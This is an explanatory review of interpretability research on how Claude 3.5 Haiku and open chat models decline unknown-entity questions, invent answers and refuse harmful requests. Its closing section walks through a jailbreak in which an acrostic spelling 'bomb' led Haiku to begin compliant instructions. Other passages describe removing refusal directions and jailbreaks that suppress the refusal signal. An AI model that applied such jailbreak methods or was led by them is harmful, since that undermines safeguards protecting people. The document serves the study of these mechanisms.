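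Setting the known-answer features to five times their normal maximum on the Batkin prompt also reduced the other two groups to 13 and 32 percent of their usual level, as expected. These results are good evidence that the groups influence whether Haiku answers.

Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Haiku decline, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as unexpected. The invented numbers show how this could happen without contradicting the graph. Raising the unfamiliar-name input for Jordan from 0.2 to 2.0 only brings the sum up to zero, still well below the threshold, because the known-answer features keep lowering it. But this is not evidence for the explanation, since it is easy to invent numbers that fit a hypothesis. Because of the unexpected result and the high strengths that the other interventions needed, Lindsey and colleagues conclude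 that they found only part of the mechanism.

Even with the "can't answer" features set to twenty times their normal maximum, Haiku still gave the correct answer, "basketball", a 34 percent probability. Something else in Haiku must support that answer or produce much of the normal refusal. The experiment shows that these features can start an apology, but not how much they contribute to an ordinary one.

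### A familiar name and a missing fact

The same circuit may explain some invented answers. When a user asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Karpathy and the paper are both known for deep learning, which makes the guess reasonable but does not explain why Haiku guessed instead of declining, as it did for Batkin.

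For comparison, the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Haiku study. Haiku apologised and replied that it could not confidently name a specific paper. The graph resembled the one for Batkin, with dialogue features and two features for unfamiliar names activating "can't answer". None of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt was active. When the researchers activated the known-answer features, the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features weakened and Haiku made up an answer. The effect grew steadily as they turned the known-answer features up.

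On the Karpathy prompt, several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active without any such help, though weakly compared with the Jordan prompt, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these known-answer and known-entity features strongly enough, "can't answer" became more active and Haiku declined. The features seem to have responded to Karpathy's name rather than to whether Haiku could recall a paper he had written. To use invented numbers again, suppose the inputs to "can't answer" are +3.0 from the dialogue format, +0.6 from Karpathy's name and −2.2 from the known-answer features. The sum is 1.4, below the threshold of 2.0, so Haiku answers. Without the −2.2, the sum would be 3.6 and Haiku would decline.

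Anyone who has heard of Michael Jordan knows his sport, but people often recognise a researcher's name without knowing their publications. A mechanism that treats a familiar name as a sign that the model knows the answer will therefore work most of the time, and fail when the model recognises the name but knows little about the person. This explanation is more specific than "the model guessed", and it leads to the testable prediction that invented answers should be common where a name is famous and the requested fact is obscure.

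Still, this explanation rests on one invented citation and one control, and Lindsey and colleagues claim only that at least some hallucinations arise this way. A model could also repeat a falsehood it learned from its training text without any such misfire. An auditor could not identify an invented answer just by checking whether a known-answer feature was active, because whether Haiku answers depends on the balance of all the inputs. Those features were weakly active both when Haiku answered about Karpathy and when it declined to answer about Batkin.

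### Recognising names before post-training

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found much of the recognition step in base models. They used public sparse autoencoders that were trained on the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using pretraining text.

They first established which names the models knew. From Wikidata, a public database of facts, they took basketball players, films, cities and songs, and had the model complete statements about each one. If the model got at least two attributes right, the researchers classed the entity as known. If it got all of them wrong, they classed it as unknown, and they dropped everything in between. Then they looked at the last token of each name and measured how often each feature was active. The score of feature $j$ as a detector of unknown entities is

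$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$ is the fraction of unknown entities on which the feature is active and $f_j^{\text{known}}$ the fraction of known ones. The score for known entities is the same difference with its sign reversed. To find features that were not tied to one subject, the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score over the four types of entity:

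$$j^{*} = \arg\max_j \; \min_{t} \; s_{j,t}^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $t$ runs over players, films, cities and songs. A feature that scored 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs would rank below one that scored 0.5 on all four. The researchers also excluded features that were often active on random text.

The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers, and they were sensitive to small changes in a name. A known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, while its unknown-entity counterpart was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent *20 Angry Men*. The unknown-entity features were also more often active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The researchers reproduced the findings in Llama 3.1 8B.

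These features also appear to be useful in factual recall. When a language model retrieves a fact, early attention heads gather the pieces of a name at its last token, and later heads move attributes such as a player's sport from there to the end of the sentence. In Gemma, those later heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Increasing the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even when the name was familiar, and increasing the known-entity feature raised it. A model that only predicts text could benefit from this, because it has no attributes to retrieve for a name absent from its training data. An attribution graph would miss the effect because it holds attention patterns fixed.

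### From recognition to refusal in the chat model

Ferrando and colleagues then tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. According to Google's technical report, its post-training included data that encouraged refusals in order to reduce made-up answers. The researchers asked the model 100 questions about unknown entities, and without intervention it declined to answer some of them. When they turned up the unknown-entity feature found in the base model, it declined almost all of them, and it also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. As a control, they turned up ten random features instead. Removing the unknown-entity feature's direction from everything the model writes to its residual stream greatly reduced the number of refusals.

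The researchers conclude that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. This is convincing for the detector, because the dictionary was built from the base model and ordinary text, yet it contained a direction that controlled a behaviour post-training encourages. The steering was strong, at about twice the normal size of the residual stream, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

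The experiment shows less clearly what the chat model does by default. Turning up the known-entity feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, although it made Gemma invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. If Gemma, like Haiku, declined by default and answered when it recognized a name, turning up that feature should have had a large effect. Adding or removing the signal for an unknown name had larger effects. This pattern fits a simpler arrangement, in which Gemma tends to answer unless something marks the name as unfamiliar. But the researchers might have chosen a poor known-entity feature, so the comparison with Haiku isn't decisive.

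A separate search in Gemma's chat models came closer to the problem with Karpathy's papers. The researchers left out every question the model had declined and looked for features that differed between correct and incorrect answers. In the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B, one feature separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 73.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In ordinary text, this feature responds to undisclosed or undecided matters, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. The model therefore had some information about its coming mistake just before it replied, but still answered. However, the feature may only have reflected how hard the question looked.

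### Does a small Qwen model decline by default?

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, reaches a different conclusion about the default. Kazei mainly studied the chat version of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and asked it 784 factual questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some questions were about well-known facts, some were about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and the rest were about events after that data ended.

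| Type of question | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the training cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |

Qwen gave a wrong answer to 156 questions about earlier facts and declined none. It named Konrad Adenauer instead of Willy Brandt as West German chancellor from 1969 to 1974, and gave the tokens in that answer an average probability of about 95 percent. Its refusals seem to depend on a cue in the question, usually a recent year, and nearly always open with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei therefore argues that Qwen attempts an answer by default and declines only as an exception, the reverse of what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku.

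Part of this could come from the choice of questions. Many of the obscure ones, such as who won the Best Actor award in 1968, are about famous things, so they resemble the Karpathy case more than the Batkin case. A model that declined by default might also get these wrong, because the familiar subject would suppress the default refusal. Kazei's results on PopQA, a public set of questions about both popular and little-known entities, make that explanation less likely. Qwen declined only 1.7 percent of the questions, while Llama 3.2 3B, Meta's small chat model, declined 62.9 percent.

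The counts also depend on the grader. Qwen graded its own answers as correct, declined or wrong. One reply it counted as a refusal falsely claimed that no 2025 film called *Mickey 17* existed. A second grader, a Gemini model with web search, reclassified 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers and 11 wrong answers as refusals. Even if all 11 concerned earlier facts, Qwen would still have given a wrong answer instead of declining for more than nine in ten of the early questions it did not answer correctly.

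Kazei also looked for the refusal inside the model. A linear classifier using Qwen's activations just before its first word distinguished upcoming refusals from wrong answers with 89.4 percent accuracy. The best classifier using only the question reached 82.0 percent, so the activations contained information beyond the question's wording. Kazei then pushed the activations along the refusal direction for 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly. When the push was nearly as large as the activations, 97 percent of the replies began with refusal wording, but only 30 percent turned out to be refusals. The others began "As of 2024" and then named somebody. Forcing the word "As" without changing the activations produced refusals at a similar rate, 37 percent.

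That gap is a reason for caution about the Haiku interventions, which Lindsey and colleagues report as probabilities of the first word. Haiku's "I" leads more plainly into an apology than Qwen's "As" does, but a 54 percent chance of "I" is not a 54 percent chance of declining. Pushing Qwen in the opposite direction, away from refusal, turned 77 percent of the refusals into wrong answers. This result can't distinguish between the two accounts, because an assistant that declined by default would also invent an answer if something suppressed the refusal.

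Kazei also searched a dictionary of 32,768 features trained on the base version of Qwen and found none that marked the wrong answers. The search did find several features for polite or hedging language. One of them, linked to the opening "As", was active on every refusal and on 49 percent of the wrong answers. The features most typical of wrong answers reflected only topic and phrasing. Kazei infers that an invented answer is the model's ordinary attempt to reply, made without the fact it needs.

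This evidence is weaker than the behavioural evidence. The dictionary accounted for only half the variance in the chat model's activations. Kazei applied it to the last layer, at the last token of the prompt, whereas Ferrando and colleagues found their detectors in the middle layers, at the name. The search could therefore have missed a known-entity feature that suppressed refusals earlier in Qwen. Haiku's circuit also gives no reason to expect a marker for invented answers, because the error in Haiku arises when features for familiar things suppress the "can't answer" features.

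The study therefore does not support the claim that chat models generally default to saying they don't know, or that hallucination in Qwen comes from failed suppression. Judging by behaviour alone, Qwen3-1.7B mostly tries to answer.

### What post-training had to supply

Kazei suggests that post-training determines whether a model declines or invents an answer by default. Meta's published recipe for Llama 3 included a factuality stage, in which developers found questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, then trained it on generated refusals to those questions. Kazei found no such stage in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5 percent of the questions about events after its training cutoff that it failed to answer correctly, against about a third for Qwen. On two public question sets, Llama's activations also predicted whether its answer would be correct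 21 to 25 percentage points better than the question text did, compared with 4 to 10 points for Qwen.

This is suggestive, but the models also differ in their pretraining data and architecture, and Kazei grouped Llama with Haiku based on its refusal rate, without tracing a circuit. A proper test would put one base model through two recipes. In the invented sums, the recipe might set the constant input from the dialogue format. If that input were +3.0, the assistant would decline unless something familiar brought the sum below the threshold. If it were +0.5, the assistant would answer unless a strong cue, such as a recent year, pushed the sum over the threshold.

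The base-model study found the part of the circuit that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, a set of directions that also plays a useful role in factual recall. The researchers needed the chat model to learn that the same directions control whether an assistant admits ignorance. Someone with only Gemma's base model could have found the directions without guessing that Google's post-training would give them this second role.

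The "can't answer" features and their constant input from the dialogue format have so far been observed only in the chat model. The strength of the default probably comes from post-training, since it varies so much between assistants, but the features themselves may predate it. Base models that refuse harmful requests when given dialogue labels might also apologise for not knowing something. Researchers could test this by asking Gemma's base model about Michael Batkin in a labelled dialogue, then turning up the unknown-entity feature. If the model began to apologise, that would suggest the link between unfamiliar names and admitting ignorance existed before post-training, which only strengthened it.

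## How the assistant comes to refuse harmful requests

Claude 3.5 Haiku opens its reply with "I" both when a user asks about an athlete it has no record of and when a user asks for something dangerous. Refusing the dangerous request takes more than detecting whether a name is familiar, because the model has to treat requests about poison, blackmail and computer break-ins as cases of one kind. Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku learned about many separate harms in pretraining, and that finetuning then joined these into a new concept, "harmful request", that leads to a refusal.

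If that is right, nobody could have found the concept by studying the base model, however good their tools. But the base model may already have had a general concept of requests that people turn down, in which case post-training only had to strengthen the link between that concept and apologizing.

### An advertisement for bleach and ammonia

The main example is the request "Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia", which Haiku declines. Mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas. Haiku will write an advertisement for either product alone, so neither word is enough to cause the refusal. The model has to infer the danger from the combination of the two substances, much as it infers Texas from Dallas.

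Finetuning taught Claude to begin refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced the token "I" as a stand-in for the decision to refuse. In their graph, features for "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia" lead to a group of features for the dangers of mixing cleaning products, which also covers related products such as vinegar. This group leads to features for harmful requests from a human. Those lead to features for an assistant that should refuse, and then to features that promote "I" at the start of a refusal. The researchers say the boundaries between these last groups are fuzzy. Features for the Human and Assistant labels also contribute.

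The graph also contains a group of features for an assistant warning a user, but the assistant and refusal features inhibit it. Because a warning would be an appropriate reply to this request, Lindsey and colleagues suspect that strong post-training towards the standard apology created this inhibition. Web pages that mention bleach and ammonia together usually do so to warn people, so pretraining alone would be unlikely to teach a model to suppress the warning.

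To test the graph, the researchers suppressed one part of it at a time and recorded Haiku's most probable reply.

| Features suppressed | Effect inside the model | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | The refusal and warning features weakened | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | The immediate refusal disappeared | Closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement |
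| Human and Assistant labels | The default refusal disappeared, and the warning features were released | An immediate warning |

When the harmful-request group was suppressed, the danger still shaped Haiku's reply, so its knowledge of the chemistry doesn't depend on that group. The group seems to lead Haiku from recognizing the danger to refusing. The late warning in the first row can be explained by the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in Haiku's own reply, which the researchers had not altered and which could activate the danger features again.

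When the dialogue features are suppressed, Haiku's reply resembles what a base model might write, but the weights still contain everything post-training changed. The researchers also went further than removing the groups, setting them to minus two or minus three times their normal activation. Each row therefore shows that a group affects the reply, but not exactly what Haiku would do if the group had never existed.

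The trace also explains only one word. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond to suicidal ideation, builds an attribution graph for each of several words in a reply and merges the graphs. It scores each feature by its average rank, which favours features that matter throughout the reply over those that matter at only one word. A merged graph for Haiku might give less weight to the features for saying "I" and more to those behind the explanation that follows.

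### Connections that hold across prompts

One advertisement isn't enough to establish that the harmful-request group responds to anything besides cleaning products. The virtual weights in an attribution graph can't establish this either, because they depend on the attention patterns for that graph's prompt. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used global weights, which estimate how strongly any two features are connected regardless of the prompt.

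A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) makes such estimates possible because each feature writes a fixed vector and responds to a fixed direction. But the raw overlap between one feature's vector and another's direction can mislead, because many pairs overlap by accident when a model packs millions of features into far fewer dimensions. Templeton and colleagues had already worried that such accidental weights could be a major obstacle to understanding circuits.

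Lindsey and colleagues used a corrected measure called target-weighted expected residual attribution. Roughly, it asks how much one feature contributes to another on the kind of text that activates the second. Suppose a feature for river names and a feature for blackmail both have a raw weight of 0.5 onto the harmful-request feature. If the river feature is never active when the harmful-request feature is, its expected contribution is zero. If the blackmail feature has an average activation of 3.0 in those cases, it contributes 1.5. (The numbers are invented.)

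The researchers started from one general harmful-request feature and followed these weights in both directions. Upstream, they found many features for particular kinds of harm, such as assassination, criminals and blackmail, which were not specific to dialogue. Downstream, deeper in the model, they found refusal features.

As a check, the researchers built attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a public dataset, and ranked features by their average influence across all the graphs. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and these also had strong global weights to one another. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than the advertisement example, because the ranking doesn't depend on a person being able to read each graph. However, averaging favours features common to most refusals and would miss one that matters only for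 a narrow topic such as forged documents. The researchers also don't report suppressing these features to see whether Haiku stops refusing.

The output vectors of these features fall into several loose clusters with related meanings. Lindsey and colleagues take the clusters as a sign that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no test. With a single test, one would expect the features to push in much the same direction.

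### The evidence that post-training made the concept

Lindsey and colleagues infer that finetuning combined features for particular harms, such as backdoors in hacked software, into general harmful-request features, which then trigger a refusal. The features for particular harms are active mostly on text like that used in pretraining, while the general ones are active mostly in Human/Assistant transcripts when the human asks for something harmful or inappropriate. Lindsey and colleagues also found very few refusal features in the dictionaries they trained only on pretraining data.

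Training might favour linking harms to refusal through one shared feature because this takes fewer connections. Suppose an assistant has to connect 50 kinds of harm to 20 features that shape a refusal. Connecting each pair directly takes 1,000 links, while connecting them all through one shared feature takes 70. But the same shortcut might also be useful in pretraining. Forum moderators, lawyers and pharmacists turn down many kinds of request, so a general category could help a model predict their replies.

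Finding few features for harmful requests in dictionaries trained only on web text is weak evidence that post-training created the concept. The dictionaries would also have few such features if the base model already had the concept but used it only when someone in a dialogue asked for something harmful, because web text would rarely activate it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of this result is 95 percent if post-training created the concept and 85 percent if the base model already had it. Someone who began with even odds would then raise the probability that post-training created it only to about 53 percent. The possibility that the base model already had the concept deserves a serious probability, since some base models refuse harmful requests once the prompt has dialogue labels.

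The claim that post-training changes the connections between existing concepts is easier to accept than the claim that it creates a new one. Chat models refuse harmful requests far more reliably than their base models, so post-training must have strengthened some part of the path from detecting harm to refusing, but it could have done that without creating a new concept.

### A general harm feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

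A result from the earlier study of Claude 3 Sonnet fits poorly with the idea that pretraining supplies only representations of separate harms. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a question about how to make an illegal drug, followed by the first word of a reply, "I". Sonnet continued with "cannot". When they estimated how much each feature contributed to that word, the largest contribution came from a general harm feature, which is active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

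The dictionary contained this feature even though its training text had no Human/Assistant dialogue. Ordinary text was therefore enough to reveal a feature that covers many kinds of harm and helped to produce a refusal. A researcher with Sonnet's base model might well have found it.

The result doesn't contradict the Haiku account outright, because a feature for harm may not be a feature for harmful requests. A newspaper report of an assault describes harm but contains no request, and a student can ask about the history of poisons without wanting to make one. Post-training could have taught the model to combine a general representation of harm with the information that a user is asking for help. Haiku's harmful-request features would then be new, but built from more general representations than Lindsey and colleagues suggest.

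The Sonnet result also has limits. The ranking came from a linear estimate at a single layer, and Templeton and colleagues don't report removing the feature to see whether the refusal changed. The analysis began with the word "I" already in place, where the Haiku trace ended, and by then Sonnet may have been largely committed to refusing. The feature's generality may also partly reflect the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues warn that a dictionary can group fine-grained concepts in different ways, so the same model might appear to have one broad harm feature with one dictionary and ten narrow ones with another.

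### Does the refusal direction represent refusal?

Research on open chat models had started from a simpler account of refusal. Arditi and colleagues (2024) tested 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that removing a single refusal direction sharply reduced refusals in all of them. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the forum post that presents the work, describes a bottleneck in which many kinds of harmful prompt activate a single intermediate "should refuse" feature, which later layers turn into the words of a refusal.

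The effect is specific to the direction. *Risk and Refusal* repeated the test on 100 harmful instructions that were not used to find the direction. In one comparison, removing it cut the refusal rate from 95 to 12 percent, while removing a random direction left the rate at 94 percent.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the direction may represent harm in general rather than refusal. Researchers find it by taking the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, which captures anything that differs between the two sets, including both harm and refusal. Interventions don't separate the two readings either. Adding the direction would make the model refuse to give a cake recipe whether it represented harm, and so made the recipe look dangerous, or represented refusal and left the model's assessment of the recipe unchanged.

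To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, researchers need cases where one occurs without the other. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. The two directions had separate effects. Under some jailbreaks, the refusal signal disappeared while the model still represented the request as harmful.

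This supports a distinction between harm and refusal, but it also makes Haiku's harmful-request features harder to interpret. They are often active on the line breaks between the user's request and the "Assistant" label, roughly where Zhao and colleagues found refusal represented in other models. Some features labeled "harmful request" may therefore already help prepare the refusal.

### Tracing harm to refusal in open models

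Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the link between harm and refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they started with the features closest to the refusal direction and kept those with the largest estimated effect on the start of a refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were kept for all seven categories, and they called these refusal features. They treated the rest, which were specific to some categories, as harm features.

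Suppressing the shared features weakened refusals more than suppressing the specific ones, even within the category that the specific ones came from. Yeo and colleagues then suppressed the harm features and measured how far the refusal features fell. If $A(F_R)$ is the normal activation of the refusal features and $A'(F_R)$ their activation after the change, the suppression rate is

$$\frac{A(F_R) - A'(F_R)}{A(F_R)}$$

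A rate of 0.5 means the refusal features lost half their activation. For comparison, the researchers also suppressed 100 times as many randomly chosen features.

| Model | Features suppressed | Suppression rate of refusal features | Drop in the probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | harm | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | random | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | harm | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | random | 0.19 | 0.04 |

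This is good evidence for the order that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku, with features for particular harms upstream of a more general group. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) also supports this order. It used three borderline prompts that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B normally answers. For one, which asked how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, the researchers found an infectious-disease feature that could trigger a refusal.

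The names Yeo and colleagues gave the features are less certain than the order. They classed a feature as a refusal feature if it appeared for every category of harm, but a feature for harmful requests in general would also appear for every category. Some of the shared features have descriptions about compliance or approval, which supports the name, but the group could easily contain both refusal features and general harm features.

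Yeo and colleagues used dictionaries from the base versions of the two models, yet found features in them that controlled refusals in the chat versions. Anthropic found very few refusal features in pretraining-only dictionaries, but the two teams identified features differently. Yeo and colleagues looked for features close to the chat model's refusal direction and tested their effects. A researcher who labels features by the text that activates them would not recognize a feature for approval as a refusal feature, even if the chat model uses it to refuse. Pretraining-only dictionaries may therefore contain more of the refusal mechanism than the feature labels indicate.

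### One direction, a cone, or thousands of features

The loose clusters in Haiku fit other evidence that a model has more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) used optimisation to look for whole regions of such directions. It describes them as cones. With orthogonal directions $\mathbf{v}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{v}_k$, the cone contains every combination

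$$\lambda_1\mathbf{v}_1 + \lambda_2\mathbf{v}_2 + \cdots + \lambda_k\mathbf{v}_k, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

With $k=2$, the cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. The weights can't be negative, because every direction in the cone has to strengthen refusal. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and checked that removing them weakened refusals. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

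A cone of directions is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding that removing one direction can be enough to stop refusals, because they didn't show that only that direction works. A five-dimensional cone also doesn't show that a model has five separate ways to refuse. Two perpendicular directions at one layer can affect the same features at the next, so geometry alone doesn't establish how many mechanisms there are.

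*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. The directions for refusals on safety and content-policy grounds are closer to one another than to those for refusals where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Yet steering along any of the directions has much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. This may be because all the refusals share a core of features, which the study identified with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), while other features affect their style. If Haiku is similar, its "can't answer" features and its harmful-request features may activate some of the same mechanisms for writing an apology.

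Refusal can also involve a very large number of features. For each of 861 harmful prompts, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) looked in the same two chat models for a small set of features that the model needed in order to refuse. Over all the prompts, this yielded 2,538 features for Gemma and 110 for Llama. Some concerned harm and violence, but most seemed to concern programming constructs or punctuation. The researchers think this may reflect the texts used to describe the features, or general grammatical structure.

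Many of the features that mattered, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, were inactive on the prompts tested. To check whether including them was a mistake, Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiment and suppressed only the active features. This stopped refusals on about 12 percent of the prompts for Gemma and 43 percent for Llama, compared with 33 and 70 percent when the full set was suppressed. The likely explanation is that some features act as backups, which become active only when others are suppressed and can then restore the refusal.

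An attribution graph would miss these backups, since it contains only features that are active on the prompt. Haiku may therefore have ways of refusing that the bleach and ammonia graph doesn't show. Backups also help explain how refusal can involve both thousands of features and a single direction. If many features write along roughly the same direction, removing that direction blocks them all, but if only a few features are suppressed, the others can still produce a refusal.

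### Dictionaries in place of checkpoints

None of these studies of chat models shows when a model acquired its refusal mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues rely on a comparison of dictionaries to infer the timing, but experiments by Kissane and colleagues on Qwen 1.5 0.5B show how such a comparison can mislead. In those experiments, a dictionary trained on web text also largely missed the chat model's refusal direction. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations over conversations captured it better, so the direction was apparently already in use before post-training. The web-text result alone might suggest that post-training had created it.

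A feature's absence from a dictionary is poor evidence that post-training created it. Finding a feature in a dictionary trained on plain text is more informative. Post-training on dialogue is unlikely to teach a model to link credit-card theft with violence in news reports, so Sonnet's general harm feature probably came from pretraining, although only examining the base checkpoint could confirm this.

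Lindsey and colleagues hypothesize about how the harmful-request features originated. The evidence so far supports only the narrower claim that Haiku uses these features mainly in dialogue, where they combine inputs about many specific harms.

A direct test would be to give Haiku's base checkpoint the Sorry-Bench requests with Human and Assistant labels, and train a dictionary on the activations. If one group of features responded similarly to requests about poison, blackmail and software backdoors, then a general concept of harmful requests existed before post-training, even if the base model seldom refused. If the researchers found only separate features for each harm, the case that post-training created the concept would be much stronger, provided they had also looked for groups of features that together represent the general concept. Only Anthropic can run this test, and the Haiku study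 does not report one.

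## Why one jailbreak partly worked

Harmful-request features can make Haiku refuse only when they are active. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model past its refusals, in which these features stayed mostly inactive until Haiku had begun to comply. The user gave Haiku a nonsense phrase whose initials spelled "bomb" and asked it to put them together and say how to make one, answering at once without reasoning step by step. Haiku wrote the word and a sentence of instructions, then said it could not give details about making explosives or weapons.

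When a user asks the same thing in plain words, Haiku refuses from the first token. In the graph for that refusal, features for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. Those activate features for requests about dangerous weapons, which combine with dialogue features to activate the harmful-request and refusal features. The researchers used this chain as a baseline to find where the jailbreak interrupted it.

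### Spelling a word without representing it

The graph for "BOMB", the first token of the reply, suggests that Haiku wrote the word without decoding it first. Haiku extracted the first letter of each word separately, and each letter activated features that promote tokens with that letter in a particular position. These influences combined only in the scores of the output tokens. Lindsey and colleagues found no earlier point at which Haiku combined the letters into a representation of the word, so the harmful-request features had nothing to respond to.

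As an example with invented numbers, suppose the paths for the first three letters each add 3 points to the score of any token with the right letter in the right place. "BOMB" then gets 9 points and "BOOK" gets 6. Probabilities grow exponentially with scores, so the 3-point difference makes "BOMB" about 20 times as likely, although nothing in the model represents an explosive. "BOMH" would also get 9 points, so something else must determine the last letter.

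Haiku did have trouble with the final B. To the researchers' surprise, the features for that letter did not raise the score of "BOMB". Haiku nearly always got the first three letters right, but had roughly a 10 percent chance of writing something like "BOMH" or "BOMBO". These errors support the account independently of the graph, since a model that had already retrieved the word "bomb" would be unlikely to misspell it. The missing feature is weaker evidence, because the cross-layer transcoder may not have learned it.

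### The word and the request stayed apart

Features for bombs and explosives became active on the word once Haiku had written it, but the reply still continued "To make a bomb". The graphs for these tokens contained mainly features for copying, grammar and giving instructions, with no strong path towards a refusal.

An attribution graph leaves out inactive features, so it couldn't show why the refusal features were inactive. The researchers searched for features related to harm or refusal that were at least slightly active on the word the model had written. They found two plausible candidates, which reached about 30 and 10 percent of their highest activation on the plain request. Two more, measured on the "Assistant" label and the line breaks before it, reached only about 2 percent.

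Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku represented the topic of bombs and the request for instructions, but had not yet combined them into a request to make a bomb. In the plain question, "make" and "bomb" appear close together, whereas in the jailbreak the user asks how to make "one" and the word "bomb" appears only in Haiku's reply. The make-a-bomb features became active when Haiku restated the request, reaching roughly 80 percent of their level on the plain question.

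To test this, the researchers activated one of the make-a-bomb features on the word "BOMB", before Haiku had restated anything, at ten times the level it later reached by itself. For comparison, they also activated early-layer features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts. The table gives the harmful-request activity as a share of its level on the word "bomb" in the plain request. It also gives the probabilities of two possible next words, "To", which begins the instructions, and "I", which begins a refusal.

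| Feature activated on the written word | Harmful-request features | "To" | "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 87% | negligible |
| "Make a bomb", at +10 | 70% | 2% | 85% |
| General "bomb" feature, at +50 | 22% | 37% | 6% |

Adding the joined concept made Haiku refuse at the next word. Adding the general feature sometimes made it refuse before the end of the sentence, but did not make refusal the most likely next step at any strength. This is good evidence that the topic of bombs alone was not enough to make Haiku refuse this prompt.

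However, the intervention was much stronger than anything in the original run. It shows that the joined concept can cause a refusal, but it doesn't quite show that the concept's absence caused the delay. The model also refused only when the researchers let its attention patterns change in response to the intervention.

The failure to connect the bomb with the request probably also happened in attention, since the model needed to bring information about both to the same position. The graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it can't show why the model didn't connect them sooner.

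### The pull of an unfinished sentence

The missing concept explains only the first part of the delay. After "To make a bomb," the make-a-bomb and harmful-request features were both active, yet Haiku usually kept going. At the comma, it had about a 5 percent chance of writing "I" and refusing. One word later, about 30 percent of completions still avoided the instructions, for example by mentioning unspecified chemicals and declining to say more.

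After Haiku had named the first ingredient, refusal became very unlikely until the end of the sentence or clause. Lindsey and colleagues checked the plausible alternatives at each position and found that Haiku nearly always continued the list. They attribute this to self-consistency and grammar, since a refusal in the middle of a list would usually make the sentence ungrammatical.

The probabilities fit this explanation, but items that often appear together in the training text would follow one another with high probability even if grammar had no influence on the model. Grammar better explains why the change came at a full stop. There, features for the start of a new sentence combined with the harmful-request features to promote "However", which had a probability of 59 percent. Another group of refusal features made "However" less likely and "I", the start of a direct refusal, more likely.

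The researchers then set the new-sentence features to zero, once with attention patterns frozen and once with attention free to change.

| New-sentence features | Attention patterns | Most likely next word | What Haiku did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Normal | "However", 59% | Refused after a contrasting word |
| Set to zero | Frozen | "I", 81% | Refused directly |
| Set to zero | Free to change | "then", 98% | Continued to comply |

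Removing the new-sentence features eliminated the refusal when attention was free to change, but affected only how the refusal began when attention was frozen. The features therefore seem to enable the refusal by changing what the model attends to, an effect the graph does not include.

Anthropic's summary for general readers describes the new sentence as a chance for Haiku to make the refusal it had failed to give earlier. This is a fair account of the timing, but the mechanism remains unexplained.

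### A similar prompt refused for a different reason

A second prompt complicates the claim that Haiku refuses once it joins "bomb" with "make". In preliminary results published in *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) gave Haiku the four letters directly, separated by spaces, in a request otherwise almost the same as the jailbreak. Haiku refused immediately. The researchers had expected this prompt to fall between the plain question and the jailbreak, with the refusal working in the usual way but perhaps a little more weakly.

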